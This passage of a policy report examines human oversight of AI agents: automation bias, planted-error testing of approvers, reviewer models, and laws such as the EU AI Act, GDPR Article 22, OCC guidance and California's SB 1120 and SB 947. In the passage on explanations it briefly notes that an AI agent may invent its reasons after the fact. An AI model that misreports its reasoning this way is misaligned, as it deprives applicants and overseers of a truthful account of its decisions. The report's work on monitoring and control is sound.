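The argument is most useful for separating overload from automation bias. Training approvers to distrust the machine would not give them more than 2.4 minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or accept that the system decides and the organisation bears the consequences. Under the second, a finance manager might be responsible for a month's automatic payments and be able to change the limits or stop the agent. The manager would not understand every payment but could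 know the error rate. Legal liability is a separate matter, and a person or company can be liable for a decision that nobody understood.

### Rules that make a flawed system look safe

A weak human check can also do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argues that most research finds people unable to do the oversight these documents expect. The requirement then gives agencies a false sense of security, lets them adopt algorithms they should have rejected, and shifts the blame to the official who signed off on the decision. A bank could likewise keep a biased lending model because a loan officer confirms each refusal.

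Green would still allow both human judgement and algorithms, but he would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. A private company has no equivalent of public approval, but its board could demand the same evidence.

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment supports Green's criticism. But his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too broad if it means that they add nothing. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, combinations of people and AI did well where people were better than the AI. An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, proposes testing oversight instead of assuming that it works, which is consistent with Green's demand for evidence. If a review process fails such a test, the organisation can redesign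 it or stop using the system.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving people fewer cases is the obvious remedy for overload. It may also help them stay attentive, because people are more likely to miss something when it is rare, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions. If five of 1,000 payments are fraudulent and fixed rules correctly release 900 good ones, the share of frauds in the approver's queue rises from 0.5% to 5%. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which also suggests that shorter queues would help, but this is not a direct comparison of short queues with long ones.

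*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, provides the best evidence for a remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

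Reviewer models can help people catch another model's errors, at least when those errors were planted. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. The light could also turn green on a wrong diagnosis if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The trial did not test evidence from outside the models, such as a new laboratory result.

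Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The order may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, though they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

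Explanations are a less dependable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is much easier than solving the problem alone. An approval screen that shows the old and new account numbers side by side makes checking easier than a paragraph on why the payment is probably genuine.

Reviewers who have only minutes need more time, but the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had enough time to think and still followed bad advice. Reviewers also need more than the power to refuse. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could reject any recommendation, and some used that freedom to discriminate against applicants whom the fair AI had favoured. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A company would also have to make sure that refusing a payment or a loan application does not count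 against the reviewer's targets.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. It cannot establish that dividing the work caused this, but it suggests giving the approver a separate job, such as phoning the supplier, instead of having them check documents the agents have already read.

A company can test whether its approvers catch errors by planting some in its approval queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from taking effect. If it plants five fake requests to change bank details each month and approvers catch 45 of the 60 in a year, the catch rate is 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Because planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, the company should base some of them on frauds that got through, and not announce when the tests will take place.

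## Laws that make people and companies answerable

Companies also keep people involved in high-risk decisions for legal reasons. When a bank refuses someone a loan, it may have to explain the refusal to the applicant, have a person review it, and pay compensation if it was unlawful. These obligations are separate, so a company can meet one and still fail another.

### Review, explanation and liability

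A duty to review concerns how the bank reaches its decision. If no person looked at the application, the bank has breached the duty even if the refusal was correct. If someone did look, the bank may have complied and still turned away a creditworthy applicant.

A duty to explain requires a company to tell applicants why it made its decision. Lenders in the United States, for example, must give the specific main reasons for refusing an application. These reasons can help an applicant correct a mistake, such as a recorded income of $14,000 when the real figure is $41,000, but a decision can be unfair even if the lender explains it accurately.

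Liability concerns who bears the consequences of the decision, which may be damages, a fine or a contract the company has to honour.

| Obligation | What a reviewer model can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Compare the decision with the records and pick out doubtful cases | Take the place of the person where the law requires one |
| Explanation | Check that the stated reasons match the application | Establish that those reasons produced the decision |
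| Liability | Prevent some harmful errors and leave a record of the checks | Pay damages or be a party in court |

A reviewer model is software, not a legal person like a company, so it cannot own property, be sued or be held liable. The applicant's claim is against the bank, or occasionally against the vendor. The bank may be able to recover some of its loss from the vendor under their contract, but this does not usually reduce what the bank owes the applicant.

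The model's records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If the reviewer flagged a refusal as doubtful and the bank went ahead without investigating, the log is useful evidence for the applicant.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simple example of liability. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page stating this policy.

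Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

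A reviewer model that compared each reply with the linked page might have caught the mistake. It could also have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care. But if the reviewer had missed the error too, Moffatt's claim would still have been against the airline. The decision does not bind other courts. It also concerns a wrong statement to a customer, so it is only indirect guidance for an agent that sends money or fires someone.

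### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and supply them or put them into service under their own name, and deployers, which use them. A company that builds its own supervisor agent for hiring could be both.

Article 14 is mostly a design duty for providers. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text with the amendments of July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

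- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let a credit agent decide most applications while a trained employee monitors it and steps in when necessary. Article 14 requires people to check each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

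A provider could build a reviewer model into the system as one of its oversight measures, for instance to alert an employee when a worker agent starts refusing far more applicants than usual. But the model cannot be the overseer, because the Act reserves that role for "natural persons".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company deploying the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work,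 and deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

"Support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time to examine each file, although the article sets no minimum and leaves the company free to organise its own staff. The monitoring duty is easier for banks to meet, because they fulfil it by following the governance rules in financial services law.

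### Which decisions the Act covers, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide on promotions and dismissals. In finance, it covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. AI in medical devices can be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

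Paying a supplier is not on either list, so the manufacturer in the invoice example could lose €48,000 without anyone breaching Article 14 or 26. The credit entry covers people, not businesses, and excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that deletes a software company's live database would normally fall outside the Act's lists too. Even a hiring tool may be exempt if it only does a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications, and does not profile people.

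These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for Annex III uses, including employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028. So there can be no evidence yet on how companies comply with the duties or whether oversight under them prevents errors.

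Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Fines go to the state, so an applicant who wants compensation for an unlawful refusal has to rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or data protection. But Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that significantly affect them, covering the role an Annex III system played and the main elements of the decision.

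### When a signature does not count

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

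A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore sometimes refuse loans automatically, as long as a human will review the case on request.

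In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

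The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

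Agent teams can create the same gap inside one company. Suppose a worker agent scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, a supervisor agent turns the score into a recommendation, and a loan officer signs. If the officer refuses everyone who scores below 40, the score determines the outcome. The judgment does not settle this case, because it concerned a score that one company supplied to another. But guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities support the same result. They require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

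The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic.

A decision that two models make without a person is still fully automated, so adding a second model does not solve the bank's problem. A low rate of reversals does not prove that the officer's review is a formality, since the agent may usually be right. Records of officers asking applicants for missing documents, or approving loans that the agent had recommended refusing, would help the bank. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that companies planning for the AI Act use the GDPR's rules on human intervention as a guide.

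The Court of Justice also clarified what an explanation must contain in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be one acceptable method.

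Rerunning an AI agent's decision with one fact changed is more informative than asking the agent for its reasons, which it may make up afterwards. If a bank's agent attributes a refusal to low income, the bank can rerun the same application with a higher income and see whether the agent still refuses it. The bank would need to run each version several times because the agent's decisions can vary even when the application is the same.

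### US bank guidance that leaves out agents

From April 2011, American bank supervisors relied on SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's own version of the 2011 text and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

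One of the new principles in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A reviewer model may help with the analysis, but it has no such standing. The guidance also advises banks to assess risk across models that share assumptions, data or methods, since one fault could affect them all at once, as it could with two agents that read the same supplier file.

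But the guidance does not cover agents. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. The definition of a model also leaves out simple rule-based software. In a single loan application, the guidance would therefore cover a traditional statistical credit score, but not the agent that acts on it or the fixed lending limit that restrains the agent.

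The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and bank supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies also said they plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

In the meantime, US bank regulators were relying on existing rules for models, vendors and consumer protection to scrutinize AI use, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). By October, examiners were asking how banks limit agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether a bank could shut them down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

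### The OCC's position on agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. This change follows an executive order, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The term does not limit the framework to exceptionally capable systems.

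OCC examiners are to consider the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system may do on its own. The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. In the lowest, people control the tool and it has no access to sensitive data, while in the highest, the system has significant autonomy and could do serious harm to customers or to the bank's finances. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In its summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects closer attention to payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. Payments therefore get more attention under the OCC's framework than under the EU's list.

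The framework distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who monitors an agent and can intervene. Both need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action. A large volume of approvals may undermine the review. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* comments that an approval process amounting to little more than a click is not necessarily meaningful oversight.

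The OCC's framework lists tests in which one language model judges another as possible evidence that controls work, alongside simulated attacks, independent challenge and audits. It also mentions limiting an agent's permissions to what it needs, capping how often it can act, and having a way to shut it down. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds to this list records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. Without such records, a bank could have trouble explaining a refusal or working out which step caused a loss.

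A bank remains accountable for a system it buys from a vendor, even if the vendor's product runs on a third company's model. If the bank's reviewer and payment agent both come from outside suppliers, the bank still has to answer for the payments they approve together. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements. Its influence will depend on what examiners ask for, and it is too recent for there to be evidence of that.

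### California's rules for doctors and employers

California goes further than the EU AI Act for some decisions by requiring a person to take part in each case. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

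This requires more than a signature, since the law specifies what the reviewer has to consider. An insurer could use an agent to gather the records and a reviewer model to look for gaps. If the doctor reads only the agent's summary, and it omits an earlier failed treatment, the insurer would struggle to show that the doctor considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a hurried doctor with the full file on screen could appear to comply.

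The ban applies to AI decisions that deny, delay or change treatment, the outcomes most likely to harm a patient. It is less clear whether a tool may approve treatment by itself. The ban does not mention approvals, but the rule that only licensed professionals may decide medical necessity could cover them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker. When a system helps with the decision, a person must oversee and verify it. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) explains that if the system was the primary evaluator, someone must review and corroborate the decision. Workers have a right to know that the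 employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

Suppose an AI agent at a warehouse recommends dismissing a packer whose output has fallen by 30%. A supervisor agent that rereads the same figures and agrees has not provided human corroboration. A manager could ask the packer what happened and learn that the conveyor had been broken for two weeks. If the manager only confirms that the 30% figure is correct, the human review will probably add very little, whether or not a court would accept it.

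Newsom vetoed an earlier bill of the same name in 2025. According to HR Dive, that bill also covered hiring and promotion, and he objected to its broad restrictions and to notification duties for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 Act covers dismissal and discipline, so any rules on a California employer's use of an agent to reject job applicants come from other laws. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes both hiring and dismissal.

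### Answerable people and prevented errors

These laws give companies good reasons to keep a person responsible for an agent's decisions. Some decisions are unlawful without one. For the rest, the company still has to answer for the result, so it needs someone who can stop the agent, explain the decision and correct it. People also face personal consequences that a reviewer model does not. A doctor who signs unjustified denials may put their medical licence at risk, and a manager can lose their job.

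Legal liability plausibly makes people more careful, but the laws and judgments are not evidence that it does. *Moffatt* establishes who pays for a wrong answer, and the SCHUFA judgment establishes when a score counts as a decision. Neither shows how many errors a human reviewer catches. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues measured how recruiters and bankers responded to a biased AI, but they faced no legal liability, so it cannot show whether liability would have changed their responses.

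Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance to prevent the error. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, usually a company, but the company may still discipline the employee who signed off on the decision.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, focuses more on whether oversight works. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and access beforehand, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends training the approvers and regularly auditing how effectively they oversee agents, partly because of automation bias. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions either way.

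SB 1120 could provide some evidence on whether mandatory review prevents errors. Californians can challenge a denial of care through an independent medical review, so researchers could compare the share of challenged denials that were overturned before and after January 2025. A fall in that share would be encouraging but not conclusive, because patients challenge only some denials and insurers may have changed their medical criteria or software in the same period. A stronger test would have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of all denials, including unchallenged ones.
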